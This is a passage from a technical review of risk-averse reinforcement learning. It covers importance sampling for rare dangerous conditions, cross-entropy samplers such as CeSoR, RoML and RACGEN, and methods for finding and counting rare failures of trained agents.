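Every valid proposal gives the same average gradient, so reducing the variance only requires reducing the average squared size of the weighted gradient. If g(τ) is the unweighted contribution of trajectory τ, the derivative of the total variance is

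−E_q[ w(τ)² · ‖g(τ)‖² · ∇ log q_ψ(τ) ].

Moving ψ the opposite way makes a trajectory more probable when its weighted contribution to the policy gradient is large. This update is itself a kind of policy gradient, in which the sampler is the learner and the reward is the squared size of the contribution. It does little to raise the probability of events that barely affect the policy's gradient, however rare they are.

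Ciosek and Whiteson proved that the policy converges to a local optimum for the natural distribution. The proof requires several technical conditions, including that the proposal gives every possible trajectory a nonzero probability. A poor proposal slows learning, but the policy still converges to such an optimum.

One test of OFFER used mountain car, a standard task in which a car has to get up a hill. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted and all penalties were 1,000 times larger. An ordinary policy gradient learned to handle the normal episodes but barely improved the overall average, which the rare episodes dominated. OFFER raised the probability of the rare episodes to about 0.8 and did far better overall, although it learned the normal episodes more slowly.

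In another version, the policy could not tell which kind of episode it was in. OFFER then raised the probability to about 0.9 and soon caught up on the normal episodes, because much of what the policy learned applied to both. These probabilities are plausible because, if the two kinds of episode had equal penalties before the multiplication, the rare ones would account for 10/(10 + 0.99), or 91%, of the expected penalty.

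OFFER must encounter an event before it can learn to sample it more often. At a natural probability of 1%, that takes about 100 episodes. An event with a probability of one in a million might never occur during training, unless the initial proposal already made it more common or milder versions led the sampler towards it.

### Using a model instead of weights

*Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, 2016) introduces ALOQ, a method that keeps the natural goal without importance weights. ALOQ is designed for slow simulators and policies with only a few parameters, such as the three joint angles of a robot arm. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the return for any combination of policy and context and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

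In each round, Bayesian optimisation first picks the policy with the highest μ + κσ, where μ is the model's estimate of the policy's expected return, σ is the uncertainty of that estimate and κ controls how much the search explores. Bayesian quadrature then picks the context that would most reduce the uncertainty about this policy's expected return. The program uses the natural probabilities only to average the model's predictions over contexts, so it can simulate dangerous contexts as often as is useful.

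In one test, the robot arm had to reach a target without hitting a wall that was occasionally close by. In another, some settings of the first joint had a 5% chance of breaking it. Two policy gradient methods, REINFORCE and TRPO, settled on poor policies in both tests and did not recover within 10,000 simulations. Both methods solved the tasks once the researchers removed the wall and the risk of breakage, so the rare events caused the failures.

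In a third test, the friction in the arm's joints was unknown, and too much torque could break the arm. The test compared ALOQ with a policy optimised for the most probable friction setting and with a version of ALOQ that drew contexts at random.

| Policy | Average cost | Episodes with a cost of 70 or more |
|---|---|---|
| ALOQ | 19.82 | 0.2% |
| Optimised for the most probable friction | 28.76 | 4.2% |
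| ALOQ with random contexts | 25.95 | 5.5% |

ALOQ avoided about 95% of the high-cost failures even though its objective was ordinary expected cost, with no extra caution. Its share of the lowest-cost episodes was 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the policy for the most probable friction. That policy ignored the possibility of a break, so accounting for breaks made ALOQ's policy both safer and better on average.

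ALOQ also chose a gait for a six-legged robot whose front and back legs might be damaged, which gave 81 possible conditions. This gait had a higher expected reward than the one random sampling found. In a simpler version with damage only to the back legs, an ALOQ policy worked on the physical robot. However, ALOQ's computing time grows with the cube of the number of simulations, and its search is impractical for neural networks with thousands of parameters.

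### Choosing the distribution that helps most

Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2019), in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, combined Bayesian optimisation with policy gradients so that the policy could be a large network. They also objected to OFFER's goal for the sampler, since the distribution with the least noisy gradient is not necessarily the one from which the policy learns most. Fingerprint policy optimisation (FPO) instead looks for the distribution that will produce the best policy after one more update. Each iteration has five steps:

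1. Bayesian optimisation chooses the parameters of the context distribution.
2. The current policy runs in contexts from that distribution.
3. A policy gradient method updates the policy on the resulting trajectories.
4. The program runs the new policy across the possible contexts and averages its returns with their natural probabilities.
5. The result goes into a Gaussian process that predicts how good the next policy will be for each choice of distribution.

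The Gaussian process cannot take thousands of network parameters as input, so it gets a short "fingerprint" of the policy. The fingerprint consists of the iteration number and a rough summary of either the states the policy visits or the actions it takes.

Step 3 uses no importance weights, so the policy gradient is biased. Step 4 accounts for the natural goal by giving a low score to any distribution that moves the policy in the wrong direction. OFFER's convergence proof does not apply here, because it requires an unbiased gradient.

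Paul, Osborne and Whiteson avoided weights partly because OFFER needs a full model of the environment's transitions to calculate them. That model is necessary if changing the proposal alters the transition probabilities throughout an episode. But if the simulator draws a context once at the start and records it, the transition probabilities cancel, and the weight is the context's natural probability divided by its probability under the proposal.

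FPO was tested on three tasks. In cliff walker, an agent earns more the closer it gets to a cliff whose position varies, and it loses 5,000 points if it falls. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot normally has a target speed of 2, but in 2% of cases the target is 4 and comes with a large bonus. In Ant, a simulated walking robot that moves faster than 2 has a 5% chance of damage that carries a large penalty. The table gives the median expected return of the final policies over ten runs, and a dash means there is no result.

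| Training method | Cliff walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | −136 | 1,071 | −1,669 |
| A new random distribution each iteration | 359 | 2,133 | 576 |
| All contexts, weighted by natural probability | – | 2,796 | 273 |
| OFFER | – | 1,097 | – |
| FPO | 442 | 5,464 | 674 |

FPO did best in all three tasks, but its HalfCheetah result depends on the rule that Bayesian optimisation uses to pick the next distribution. With a different rule and the same fingerprint, the median was 3,187. The third row is surprising because that method runs every context and weights it by its natural probability, which removes the noise from sampling contexts. Paul, Osborne and Whiteson attribute FPO's advantage to active selection and to its freedom to accept some bias in exchange for less noise.

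Their Ant experiment suggests that the distribution doesn't always have to be chosen precisely. FPO kept the probability of damage at around 0.5. When the researchers fixed it at values between 0.3 and 0.7 throughout training, the policies learned more slowly at first but eventually all did as well as FPO's. The lack of correction did little harm here because staying slow is the better policy whether the chance of damage is 5% or 50%.

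### When the weights fail

Importance weights work well when the simulator samples from altered probabilities only once per episode. If it alters the probabilities at every step, the weight becomes a product of many ratios.

In Greenberg and colleagues' driving game, the leader makes 20 choices per episode and brakes hard with probability 0.002 each time. If the simulator raises this probability to 0.1, every hard brake multiplies the episode's weight by 0.02, and every other choice multiplies it by about 1.11. The weight is then 7.9 for an episode with no hard brakes, 0.14 with one and 0.003 with two. As a rule of thumb, n weighted episodes provide about as much information as n/E[w²] unweighted ones. Here E[w²] is 7.6, so a batch of 400 weighted episodes provides about as much information as 53 unweighted ones.

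With 200 choices instead of 20, E[w²] would be about 640 million, and the batch would be worth less than a millionth of an episode. A typical episode would have 20 hard brakes and a weight of around 10⁻²⁶. The average weight would still be 1, but only because about one episode in 1.4 billion would have no hard braking and a weight of nearly a billion. Because of this problem, known as the curse of horizon, the estimated gradient would be close to zero in almost every batch and enormous in a very rare one.

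A designer can often prevent the problem with a better proposal, such as a mixture that draws half the episodes from the natural distribution. If the program calculates the weights for the whole mixture, q(x) is always at least half of p(x), so no weight can exceed 2, however long the episodes are.

When the weights still vary too much, **per-decision weights** help by multiplying each reward only by the ratios up to that point, because later events cannot have affected it. In the driving game, the reward after the leader's first choice would be multiplied by one ratio instead of 20. The estimate remains unbiased, but rewards late in a long episode are still multiplied by many ratios.

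**Self-normalising** divides the weighted sum of returns by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of episodes. If every episode returned 8, an ordinary weighted average would still vary with the weights in each batch, but a self-normalised one would always be 8. The self-normalised average is biased in small batches, but the bias disappears as the batch grows.

**Clipping** caps the weights so they can't become extremely large, but it can change the goal. In the last row of the first table, capping the weight of ordinary episodes at 10 would move the average estimate from −0.001 to −0.99. The policy would again train as if danger were more common than it is, which the weights were meant to prevent.

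Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, ran into these problems when they used weights in the opposite direction. They wanted to train policies that withstand an attacker who slightly alters what the agent observes. Their method, Advis, collects trajectories without an attacker and reweights them to estimate the return under attack. The weights compare probabilities of the policy's actions, not of events in the environment. Advis also changes the goal by adding a term for performance under attack to the training objective.

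For each action in a trajectory, Advis calculates how far an attack could lower the action's probability if it is good, or raise it if it is bad. It divides this worst-case probability by the probability the policy actually gave the action, then multiplies the ratios over time. The worst-case probabilities may not add up to 1, because the calculation can assume a different attack for each possible action. The estimate is therefore approximate even before any clipping.

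Andam and colleagues report that the weights can shrink to zero or grow extremely large because the policy under attack may behave very differently from the one that collected the data. They increase the permitted strength of the attack gradually during training and calculate the weights over short stretches of each trajectory. They compared per-decision weights, self-normalised weights and a combination of both. Self-normalising was worth the small bias it adds because it generally gave more robust policies, especially against the strongest attacks. The combination had the least variance.

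They tested the finished policies against 2,328 trained attackers per agent on three simulated robots. Advis had the highest return under the most damaging attack on all three:

| Robot | Advis, worst attack | Best rival, worst attack | Advis, no attack | Best rival, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,111 | 4,028 | 4,781 | 5,666 |
| Hopper | 1,569 | 1,129 | 2,600 | 3,555 |
| Walker2d | 2,155 | 1,624 | 4,627 | 6,403 |

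The HalfCheetah lead is small compared with the standard deviations of both methods, which are above 500. The gains on Hopper and Walker2d are larger, but without an attack, Advis scored over 25% less than the best rival on both robots.

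## How does a sampler learn which conditions are dangerous while the policy changes?

A risk-averse objective needs a sampler that finds the contexts with the worst returns. These contexts change as the policy learns, so a fixed list of them soon goes out of date. CeSoR (cross-entropy soft risk), the algorithm that Greenberg and colleagues tested on the driving game, refits its sampler after every batch. It also deals with blindness to success, which can stop a policy trained on CVaR from learning at all.

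### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small maze. The agent starts at a random point in the lower-left quarter and earns 16 points for reaching a target. It loses 1 point per step, up to 32 points. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts a random amount that averages 32 points. The agent observes only its own position, so it cannot tell whether a guard is there.

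Crossing the zone loses 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points on average, fewer than the extra steps on the long route lose, so the short route has the highest expected return. However, the charges follow an exponential distribution, which occasionally produces very large values. In the worst 5% of crossings, the average charge is 32 × (1 + ln 4), or about 76 points, so the long route is best for CVaR at α = 5%. An agent that never reaches the guard or the target always gets a return of −32, which is better than the short route by this measure but much worse than the long one.

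The table shows the results of several training methods. QR-DQN is a method that learns the whole distribution of returns for each action.

| Training method | Average return | CVaR, α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| QR-DQN, maximising expected return | 3 | −73 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| QR-DQN, maximising CVaR | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

The two methods that maximised expected return took the short route. The standard CVaR methods avoided the guard but never learned to reach the target. Only CeSoR found the long route, and its average return was 2 points lower than that of the ordinary policy gradient.

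### How training gets stuck

The CVaR policy gradient failed even though it sampled good episodes, in which the agent took the long route to the target. At the start of training, about 10% of episodes happened to reach the target by this route and about 70% by the short one. As training discouraged the short route, the share of long-route episodes rose to as much as 50% around the 15th batch. But the optimiser received only the 20 worst episodes in each batch of 400, and these never included a long-route episode.

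After about ten batches, the 20 worst episodes were usually all ones in which the agent reached neither the guard nor the target. Each returned −32, so the estimated quantile was also −32 and the CVaR gradient was zero.

Greenberg and colleagues call this flat stretch of returns a tail barrier. A policy has a β-tail barrier if the worst fraction β of its trajectories all have the same return. If β is larger than α, the true α-quantile lies on the barrier and the gradient vanishes. Any environment with discrete rewards can produce a tail barrier. In the maze, the barrier eventually covered about 90% of trajectories.

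A batch can still escape by chance if it contains so few trajectories on the barrier that better ones enter the worst fraction α. Greenberg and colleagues proved that the probability of this happening at least once in n batches of N trajectories is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²).

For example, if α = 5%, β = 25% and N = 400, a batch contains 100 barrier trajectories on average, and escape requires fewer than 20. The probability of escape is at most exp(−32), about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴, in one batch and below 10⁻⁷ over a million batches.

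The proof uses the fact that a zero gradient leaves the policy unchanged, so the next batch comes from the same distribution and has the same small chance of escape. In practice, the Adam optimiser carries over part of its earlier updates, which can keep the policy changing for a while. This did not help in the maze, because those earlier updates had led the policy to the barrier.

The bound is useful only if the barrier is clearly wider than α. With β = 10%, the bound exceeds 1 after eight batches, so it guarantees nothing. For a wide barrier, larger batches make escape less likely because the share of barrier trajectories in a batch varies less around β. Starting from a policy trained on expected return does not solve the problem either, since that policy already prefers the short route.

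### What CeSoR does in each batch

A return can be low because the conditions were bad or because the policy acted badly. The standard CVaR gradient selects trajectories by their return alone, so it cannot separate these two causes. CeSoR uses the sampler to find bad conditions and initially lets the policy learn from both its successes and its failures under those conditions.

The context in the maze consists of whether a guard is present and how much the guard charges. The sampler controls two parameters, the probability of a guard and the average charge. With the standard settings, Greenberg and colleagues' algorithm repeats the following steps:

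1. Draw 80 contexts from the natural distribution and 320 from the sampler's current distribution.
2. Give each natural context a weight of 1 and each of the others its importance weight, limited to between 1/5 and 5.
3. Run the current policy once in each context.
4. Set a threshold for the sampler. This is either the α-quantile of the returns in the natural contexts or the 20% quantile of all 400 returns, whichever is higher.
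5. Refit the sampler to the contexts whose returns are at or below the threshold.
6. Update the policy with the CVaR gradient at a temporary risk level α′, which starts near 1 and falls to α.

Step 5 is the cross-entropy method, a general technique for sampling rare events. Ideally, the sampler would reproduce the worst fraction α of natural episodes exactly. The method looks for the parameters φ that bring the sampler's distribution D_φ as close to this as possible, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In practice, this means choosing φ to maximise

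Σ w · log D_φ(C)

over the contexts C selected in step 5, where w is each context's importance weight. In the maze, the calculation is just two weighted averages. The new probability of a guard is the weighted share of selected episodes that had one, and the new average charge is the weighted average of their charges.

Suppose the policy always takes the short route. In the first batch, all contexts come from the natural distribution, and the worst 20% of episodes are the ones with a guard. The first refit therefore puts a guard in almost every episode but leaves the average charge at about 32. In the second batch, high charges are common enough for the threshold to reach the natural 5% quantile, a charge of about 44. The charges above that threshold have a mean of about 76, so the second refit raises the average charge to that value. The sampler has now found the conditions behind the worst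 5% of natural episodes without any information about what its two parameters mean.

Using the 20% quantile makes these refits less noisy because it gives them more episodes to fit. In the first batch, the worst 20% contains 80 episodes, compared with 20 in the worst 5%.

Once the policy has learned to avoid the guard's zone, the charge no longer affects its return. The worst episodes then have the same weighted mix of contexts as any others, so the refits move the sampler back towards the natural distribution, as Greenberg and colleagues observed in the maze. If the policy went back to the short route, the refits would make guards more common again.

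The 80 natural contexts in each batch make this kind of change possible because they keep the whole range of contexts represented. A sampler that drew only from a small set of dangerous contexts could miss a new danger elsewhere. The natural contexts also provide the estimate of the natural α-quantile, which is rough when α is small. At α = 1%, the estimate is the worst of the 80 returns.

The temporary risk level in step 6 is called soft risk. At step m of M, it is

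α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α) · m/(0.8M)).

In the maze, where α = 5% and M = 250, the optimiser uses about half of the return distribution at step 100 and reaches the final level of 5% at step 200. At the start of training, α′ is close to 1, so a tail barrier cannot be wider than α′ and the gradient does not vanish. The schedule is a heuristic, and Greenberg and colleagues leave the search for a better one to future work.

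### Why CeSoR needs both parts

Greenberg and colleagues also tested each half of CeSoR alone. CeR has the cross-entropy sampler but keeps the optimiser's risk level at α throughout. Like the standard CVaR gradient, it failed in the maze because the optimiser discarded every successful episode, so sampling more dangerous contexts did not help.

SoR has the soft risk schedule but draws all its contexts from the natural distribution. Its optimiser received the successful long-route episodes, but at a high α′ the short route scored better. By the time α′ was low enough to discourage the short route, the policy had stopped taking the long route.

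*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to soft risk in general, that training may get stuck at the risk-neutral policy if the risk-averse one is very different. SoR's result in the maze supports this objection. In CeSoR, the sampler is supposed to prevent this problem by making the short route look dangerous from the beginning.

The importance weights complicate this explanation, because exact weights would cancel the effect of oversampling, and CeSoR would follow the same average gradient as SoR with less noise. The extra caution probably comes from the limit on the weights. Suppose the sampler puts a guard in 95% of its episodes, with charges still averaging 32. An episode without a guard should have a weight of 0.8/0.05 = 16, but the limit reduces it to 5. Over the whole batch, episodes with a guard then make up about 36% of the total weight instead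 of 20%, and the average loss from crossing appears to be about 11 points instead of 6.4.

The average returns in the table suggest that the long route takes about 8 more steps than the short one. An apparent loss of 11 points on the short route would therefore be enough to make the long route better, even for an optimiser that maximised expected return. Greenberg and colleagues introduced the limit for numerical stability, but it probably also makes the goal more cautious. A run with exact weights would show how much CeSoR depends on this effect.

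### How much noise the sampler can remove

The sampler also makes better use of each batch. Greenberg and colleagues proved that if the sampler could draw trajectories directly from the worst fraction α, the variance of the CVaR gradient estimate would fall to at most α times its original value. At α = 5%, the variance would fall at least 20-fold, making up for the trajectories that the standard method discards.

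The factor α comes from the weights. Tail trajectories would be 1/α times as common as they naturally are, so each would have a weight of α. The variance depends on the squared weight, α², times the higher frequency, 1/α, which leaves α. The result assumes no error in the quantile estimate.

In practice, the reduction is smaller because the sampler controls only the context, not the policy's random actions or any other randomness that the context leaves out. It is also limited to the family of distributions that the designer specified. In the maze, for example, it can raise the average charge, but an exponential distribution will still produce some small charges. Errors in the quantile can make the importance weights extremely large, so CeSoR limits the weights and never excludes a context that occurs naturally. Both precautions move the sampler further from the ideal.

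In a separate test without a policy, contexts were uniform between 0 and 1 and the return equaled the context. The target was the worst 10%, which has an average of 0.05. The sampler could use only beta distributions, which always cover the whole range from 0 to 1, so it could not reproduce this tail. The average of its samples still reached 0.05 within two refits.

### Results in driving and server allocation

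In the driving game, Greenberg and colleagues set α to 1% and let the sampler control the probabilities of the leader's five actions. To get learning started, they began with six-second episodes and gradually lengthened them to 30 seconds.

CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than that of the ordinary policy gradient and the standard CVaR gradient. Its car kept a greater distance, accelerated and braked less often, and avoided the rare collisions that the ordinary policy gradient's car had. The standard CVaR gradient did not learn a reasonable policy and had a worse CVaR than the ordinary policy gradient, which ignored risk.

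The sampler made the leader turn and brake hard more often. For most of training, the average return in the contexts it drew was close to the policy's CVaR at 1% under the natural distribution. Unlike in the maze, the sampler did not go back to that distribution, because no policy can make the leader's behaviour irrelevant.

The third benchmark simulates a computer service for one hour. About three requests normally arrive per second, and each takes a server one second on average. A sudden peak occurs about once in 72 episodes and doubles the arrival rate, which then falls back over several minutes. Once a minute, the agent can add or remove one server, but a new server takes two minutes to start. The cost combines the users' waiting time with the price of the servers. The target was again α = 1%, and the sampler controlled how often peaks occurred.

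| Training method | Usual number of servers | CeSoR's CVaR cost in comparison | CeSoR's average cost in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | 44% lower | 7% higher |
| CVaR policy gradient | 8 | 17% lower | 33% lower |

CeSoR usually ran five servers and added more when a peak arrived. The standard CVaR gradient kept eight running all the time, which was expensive in ordinary hours and still gave a worse result in the tail. The difference in CVaR therefore understates CeSoR's advantage.

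This task was difficult for the sampler because it should ideally put exactly one peak in most episodes, but the available distributions could not make one peak likely without also producing episodes with several. The sampler also failed when the researchers refitted it to the worst 30% of each batch instead of the worst 20%. They consider this failure easy to detect because the average return of the sampled episodes stays close to the natural average. In the maze and the driving game, refitting to any share from the worst 5% to the worst 30% worked about equally well.

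In new runs on the driving and server tasks, CeR and SoR both had worse CVaR and average return than CeSoR, which makes it less likely that the need for both parts is specific to the maze. However, the policies were very small, with at most one hidden layer of 32 neurons. The reported spread is across test episodes, so it does not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

### RoML: oversampling hard tasks

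Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023) applied the same sampler to meta-reinforcement learning in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*. In meta-reinforcement learning, the agent faces many related tasks, such as driving in different weather, and has to adapt to each one from experience. It is not told which task it has been given, but it can infer this from its memory of what happened earlier in the task.

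Their method, RoML (robust meta-reinforcement learning), aims to maximise the CVaR of the average return per task. This differs from the CVaR of individual trajectories because luck within a task averages out. The objective therefore protects against hard conditions but not against rare bad luck under ordinary ones. For example, if a car crashed once in 1,000 trips on every type of road, no type would stand out as especially bad.

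With this objective, updating the policy does not move probability into or out of the tail, because a policy can change the probability of a trajectory but not the probability of a task. The gradient therefore does not need the quantile as its baseline, and designers can use modern policy gradient methods with learned baselines. The policy also learns from both good and bad attempts at each hard task, which makes blindness to success less of a problem.

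The simplest version, CVaR-ML, trains on the worst fraction α of tasks in each batch and discards the rest. RoML instead oversamples hard tasks with the cross-entropy method and passes the whole batch to an existing meta-learning algorithm. It uses importance weights to refit the sampler but not to correct the policy update, so the oversampling makes the objective risk-averse. If the sampler reproduced the worst 5% of tasks exactly, ordinary training on its tasks would maximise CVaR at 5%. If it shifts only part of the way towards those tasks, the objective lies between CVaR and expected return.

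In one test, an agent can take a short route over a slippery bridge or a longer, safe one. The weather varies between tasks, and more rain makes a fall more likely. The agent trained with the original algorithm, VariBAD, learned to cross the bridge and occasionally fell. The agents trained with RoML and CVaR-ML both learned to take the longer route, but the RoML agent learned much faster.

The other tests used 12 sets of tasks with simulated robots, whose target speed, mass or other properties varied. The researchers set α to 5% and repeated each experiment 30 times. They added RoML to VariBAD in all 12 cases and to another algorithm, PEARL, in six. RoML improved the CVaR in all 18 comparisons and the average return in five of them. The size of the gain varied a lot:

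| Tasks and original algorithm | CVaR, original | CVaR, with RoML | Average, original | Average, with RoML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, varying mass (VariBAD) | 1,072 | 1,259 | 1,558 | 1,581 |
| Humanoid, varying mass (VariBAD) | 1,283 | 1,378 | 1,645 | 1,580 |
| Ant, varying body (VariBAD) | 1,365 | 1,368 | 1,476 | 1,472 |
| HalfCheetah, varying body (PEARL) | 800 | 808 | 1,655 | 1,437 |

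RoML improved both measures in the first row. In the last row, it raised CVaR by 1% but lowered the average return by 13%, a trade few designers would accept. The count of 18 out of 18 is good evidence that the method moves policies in the intended direction, but not that the trade is always worthwhile.

CVaR-ML failed on all the HalfCheetah tasks. With varying mass, for example, its CVaR was 38. The researchers suggest that discarding most tasks left too little data for each update. CeSoR also did poorly on HalfCheetah, with a CVaR of 902 when mass varied.

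A sampler that keeps oversampling early failures as the policy changes can do worse than no oversampling. In one test, a simple sampler tried 100 tasks at the start of training, stored the five with the lowest returns and drew only from those five afterwards. Its CVaR was lower than that of VariBAD without oversampling in three of the four sets of tasks and about the same in the fourth. On one set, it scored 1,340, compared with 1,536 for VariBAD and 1,697 for RoML. The five tasks may have stopped being the hardest as the policy changed, or five tasks may be too few to learn from even if they remain the hardest. The test does not separate these causes.

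### RACGEN: two curricula at once

An untrained policy may do so badly in the most dangerous contexts that it learns little from them. *Risk-Aware Curriculum Generation for Heavy-Tailed Task Distributions* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues) therefore combines the cross-entropy sampler with a curriculum that starts with easy contexts and gradually introduces harder ones.

Koprulu and colleagues studied contexts with heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are individually rare but common as a group. In a Cauchy distribution, about 20% of values lie more than three scale units from the centre, whereas only 0.3% of values in a normal distribution lie more than three standard deviations away. (The paper puts the Cauchy figure at about 65%, which does not agree with the formula it gives for the distribution.) With heavy tails, poor performance in rare contexts can noticeably lower the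 ordinary expected return, which their method, RACGEN, aims to maximise.

The main curriculum moves from easy contexts towards the natural distribution. Each update brings the curriculum as close to that distribution as possible while keeping the policy's estimated return above a set minimum and limiting how much the contexts change at once. An auxiliary curriculum uses the cross-entropy method to find the contexts with the lowest returns within the current main curriculum. The policy trains on contexts from both.

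RACGEN also uses a soft risk schedule, but applies it to the sampler rather than to the policy's objective. The auxiliary curriculum starts with contexts of every difficulty and gradually concentrates on the worst, so the dangers it presents become harder as the main curriculum does. As in RoML, the policy update has no importance weights, so the extra dangerous contexts shift the training goal towards caution. Evaluation still uses the expected return under the natural distribution of contexts.

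In one test, the agent had to steer through a door whose position and width varied. RACGEN had the highest returns over ten training runs. Two simpler methods improved faster at first but then plateaued. One sampled conditions at their natural frequency. The other added the cross-entropy sampler but had no main curriculum, so oversampling dangerous conditions was not enough in this test without introducing them gradually.

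The other test was a lunar lander with varying gravity and wind. RACGEN again had the highest median return, but the cross-entropy sampler without a main curriculum also did significantly better than the remaining methods, which suggests that most of the gain came from oversampling dangerous contexts. RACGEN did best in high-risk and medium-risk contexts and somewhat worse than other methods in the easiest ones, which Koprulu and colleagues attribute to the time it spends training on hard contexts. Each method had only five training runs.

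In the door test, a version of RACGEN that assumed a normal distribution instead of a Cauchy one did only about as well as CURROT, a curriculum method with no special treatment of risk. RACGEN's advantage over CURROT therefore depended on knowing what kind of distribution the contexts came from.

### What the designer has to know and control

CeSoR, RoML and RACGEN can all find which values of a context are dangerous, but the designer has to choose which variables the context includes. If the maze's designer had let the sampler control only the starting position, the sampler could not have made guards more common. The designer also has to know the natural distribution to calculate the weights.

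The choice of distribution family also matters. Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues note that a family with a single peak can oversample hard tasks only around one point. If a car struggled in both very light and very heavy traffic, such a sampler could concentrate on only one of them. The method also needs similar contexts to be similarly dangerous so that it can find the dangerous ones from a limited number of episodes, which makes it harder to apply to a list of unrelated tasks.

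Finally, the designer must be able to produce the chosen conditions. This is usually easy in a simulator and sometimes possible outside one. A company that collects driving data can send its cars out at dangerous hours or on dangerous roads, but it cannot make another driver brake. Mead and colleagues raise this need for control as a limitation of CeSoR. Like Luo and Delage, they instead change how the CVaR objective treats good trajectories so that the policy can learn from them without a special sampler.

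## How are failures found and counted once the agent rarely fails?

A policy trained on dangerous conditions may fail so rarely that ordinary testing reveals no failures. Its designers still need to find the situations in which it fails and estimate how often it will fail when conditions occur at their natural frequencies. Samplers that seek out danger can help with both tasks, but one that finds failures quickly can also give a badly wrong estimate of how often they occur.

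### What random testing costs

The usual test is to run the policy on episodes drawn from the natural distribution. A policy that fails with probability ε per episode gets through n episodes without a failure with probability (1 − ε)^n, or about exp(−εn). This probability is 37% after 1/ε episodes and falls to 5% after about 3/ε. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester therefore needs about three million episodes without a failure.

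*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to drive at least 100 million miles to rule out that its car crashes more often than that and so does more harm than good. Measuring a failure rate takes even more testing than showing that it is below some limit. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) calculates that estimating a probability of one in a billion to within 10% takes about 100 billion episodes.

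When an agent rarely fails, testing it can take more episodes than training it. Uesato and colleagues trained simulated humanoid robots to stand without falling, using just under 300,000 episodes for each. The median robot fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so even 300,000 random test episodes would have a 6.5% chance of finding no falls. Most testers would run far fewer and could easily conclude that the robot never falls.

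### Learning from weaker agents

A tester could skip most of these episodes by predicting which starting conditions are dangerous. The finished agent fails too rarely to train such a predictor, so Uesato and colleagues used the failures of its earlier versions, which were recorded in the training log. They excluded data from the beginning of training, when the agent failed very often. Their predictor is a neural network that estimates the probability of failure from the starting condition and a description of the agent. The description includes how far training had progressed and how much random noise the training program was adding to the agent's actions.

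To search for a failure, the program draws many starting conditions from the natural distribution and runs the agent only in the one where a predictor gives the highest probability of failure. It repeats this with new draws until the agent fails. The new draws are there because the predictor may be wrong about which condition is most dangerous. If it were perfect, the fastest search would be to test the most dangerous condition repeatedly.

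Uesato and colleagues tested the search on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall. The starting condition was the initial pose for the humanoid and the shape of the track for the car. The table gives the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure, as the median and range over five agents.

| Test method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
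| Guided by the predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |

For the humanoid, this reduced the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

Indago, the tool presented in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023), searches more actively by changing a starting condition in whatever way most increases the predicted probability of failure. Across three tasks, it found 50% more failures than Uesato and colleagues' method. Its predictor for a parking task had a precision of 24% and a recall of 17%, so about three in four of its warnings were false and it missed about five in six failures. This is good enough for finding some failures, but an estimate of the failure rate must also account for the ones it misses.

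Testers can also use what people already know about a task. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out that low reward is a poor guide to the failures of a well-trained agent, because its rewards are high almost everywhere. The paper's method instead uses knowledge of the task to focus on conditions likely to be difficult, and this reduced testing effort by over 50% compared with random tests.

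### Why counting failures takes a different sampler

To estimate the failure rate, Uesato and colleagues draw starting conditions from a proposal distribution q(x) and multiply each failure by its importance weight, p(x)/q(x), which keeps the estimate correct on average. If f(x) is the probability of failure in condition x, the least noisy proposal is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · √f(x).

The square root comes from the variance. A test in condition x fails with probability f(x) and then contributes p(x)/q(x), so the average squared contribution is

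Σ q(x) · f(x) · (p(x)/q(x))² = Σ p(x)² · f(x) / q(x).

The proposal above minimizes this sum. The square root matters because the same starting condition can end well or badly, depending on chance events that the tester doesn't control. If the starting condition fully determined the outcome, f(x) would always be 0 or 1 and the square root would make no difference.

If every condition has some chance of failure, sampling in proportion to p(x) · f(x), without the square root, finds far more failures than natural sampling but estimates the failure rate no more accurately. The sum equals Σ p(x) · f(x) in both cases.

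Suppose 1% of tracks are hard and cause a crash 25% of the time, while the rest cause a crash once in 10,000 runs. The true crash rate is 0.26%.

| Proposal | Share of hard tracks | Tests that end in a crash | Variance of one test's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1% | 0.26% | 0.0026 |
| Natural × √f | 34% | 8.4% | 0.0002 |
| Natural × f | 96% | 24% | 0.0026 |

In the last row, ordinary tracks make up 4% of tests. A crash on an ordinary track is very rare but has a weight of 26, compared with 0.01 for a crash on a hard track. The square root keeps ordinary tracks at 66% of tests and reduces their weight to 1.5.

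With this proposal, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 driving episodes to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. These reductions, of about 14 and 34 times, are much smaller than the 198 and 3,100 times for the search, because a search can stop at one failure but an estimate has to cover every kind of failure.

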